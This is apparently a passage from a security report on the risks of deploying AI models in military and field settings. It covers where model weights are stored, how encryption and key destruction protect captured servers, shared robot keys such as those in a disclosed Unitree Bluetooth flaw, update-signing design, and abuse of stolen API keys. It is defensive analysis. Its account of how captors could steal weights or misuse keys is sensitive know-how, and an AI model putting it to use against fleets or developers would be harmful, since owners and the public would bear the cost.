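The fullest public statement on military deployment, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), says that OpenAI's models for classified work run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, meaning computers in the field or inside machines. OpenAI also runs the classifiers and other safeguards itself. It says it keeps the models in the cloud to control how they are used, since a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This also keeps the weights off machines that an enemy might capture.

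This is OpenAI's own account of its contract, and it doesn't bind other developers. The "cloud" may also be a building that OpenAI doesn't control, because governments have separate data centres for classified work. Weights there may be well guarded, but OpenAI would have to rely partly on someone else's guards and staff.

Some developers have already arranged for their frontier models to run on hardware in other organizations' buildings. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini on servers on customers' own premises, including servers with no outside connection. An intruder or a dishonest employee is a more realistic threat at these sites than an invading army, and the thief would still have to get past any encryption.

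No developer appears to have publicly confirmed putting a closed frontier model on a vehicle or weapon, but it would be physically possible. A model the size of Kimi K2 could run on 16 chips, which fit in two large servers that together draw up to about 29 kilowatts. A ship or a truck with a generator could carry these servers, but a small attack drone couldn't. Captured machines holding frontier weights are therefore most likely to be found in command posts, ships and mobile data centres.

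The chance of losing a copy rises quickly as a model is spread across more sites. Suppose an army runs the same model at 20 forward sites, each with an independent 1% chance a year of falling to an enemy who can read the weights. The chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year. With the $2.6 billion loss from the worked example, the expected loss is about $470 million, more than three times the expected loss for a laboratory with a 5% chance of theft.

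Encryption can greatly reduce that risk. Soldiers abandoning a site don't have time to wipe 2 TB, but they can destroy a short key and make the whole file unreadable. This can fail if the enemy captures the server while it is running, because the key and the weights may still be in memory. An assessor should first ask whether the model still works with every outside connection cut. If it does, the weights are on the premises, and the assessor should then ask who could get the key.

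### Keys stored on the machine

A connected car or robot usually stores a secret, such as a password or cryptographic key, that identifies it to its maker's servers when it fetches maps and updates or sends back recordings. Someone who reads the secret can pretend to be that machine. If the system is well designed, they can reach only the machine's own records, but a poorly designed one may also expose other customers' recordings or the images that the maker uses for training.

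A captured machine matters more if it holds the secret used to sign software updates. A careful maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its own network. Each machine stores only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so a captor who reads it can't use it to send software to other machines. If the maker instead uses one secret for both signing and checking and puts it on every machine, a single capture could give the captor control of the whole fleet.

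The TU Berlin team recovered keys from a Tesla's computer. Keys taken from one machine can give access to others that share them. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its Go2 robot dog and G1 humanoid. The robots used the same built-in keys to set up a wireless connection. Anyone who had learned the keys from one robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

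The attack did not involve the robots' AI models, and encrypting the weights would not have stopped it. Bluetooth's short range limited how far the attack could spread, and the disclosed flaw gave access to other robots, not to Unitree's own network. A shared key that worked over the internet could have exposed every connected robot at once.

Access to the maker's network could be even worse. If a captured machine held a key to files like those GTG-20006 stole from the drone industry, its captor could download them, perhaps along with the labelled images needed to retrain the model.

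Some machines also store a key for a frontier model that they use over the internet. The key lets the captor use the model at the owner's expense, but it doesn't give them the weights, and the developer can cancel it. This is easy when only one machine uses the key and its owner reports the machine missing. If thousands of machines share the key, cancelling it cuts them all off, so the machines' maker may hesitate while the captor keeps using it.

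A maker can test for this exception by giving one of its machines to a security team, assuming the team will read everything on it, and seeing what else the team can reach. If the team can reach only that machine's own records, losing the machine exposes little more than what is on it. If the team can reach other machines or the training data, the maker should judge a capture by the size of the fleet or the value of the data, however small the onboard model is.

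### Which exceptions exist now

| Feature | State in early December 2026 | What would show that the exception had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fleet | Shared faults exist, but there is no known attack that exploited one across a fleet | An outsider causes the same dangerous error in many cars before the maker can restrict them |
| Large onboard model | Computers can hold about 180 billion parameters, but many suitable models are free | A closed onboard model clearly beats every free model at something dangerous |
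| Frontier weights outside the developer's data centres | On some customers' premises, but not confirmed on vehicles or weapons | A developer or army confirms that a closed frontier model runs in the field without a link |
| Stored keys | Exists now in machines that share keys | A test shows that one machine's secrets open other machines or the maker's servers |

The second exception depends most on hardware. Jetson Thor has twice the memory of the largest Jetson Orin, which came out between two and three years earlier. A robot's computer would need about 2 TB of memory, 16 times what Jetson Thor has, to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits with the same share of memory left free. Reaching that would take four more doublings, or about 12 years if each takes three years, and frontier models will probably have grown by then.

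Better small models could make captures matter more sooner. A model with 100 billion parameters may eventually do what only a trillion-parameter model can do now. But free small models will improve too, so a capture would matter only if the robot's model remained much more capable than the free ones.

An army could already carry the servers needed to run a frontier model to the battlefield by truck, so the third exception could occur as soon as a developer agreed to supply the weights. The public might not hear about it until much later.
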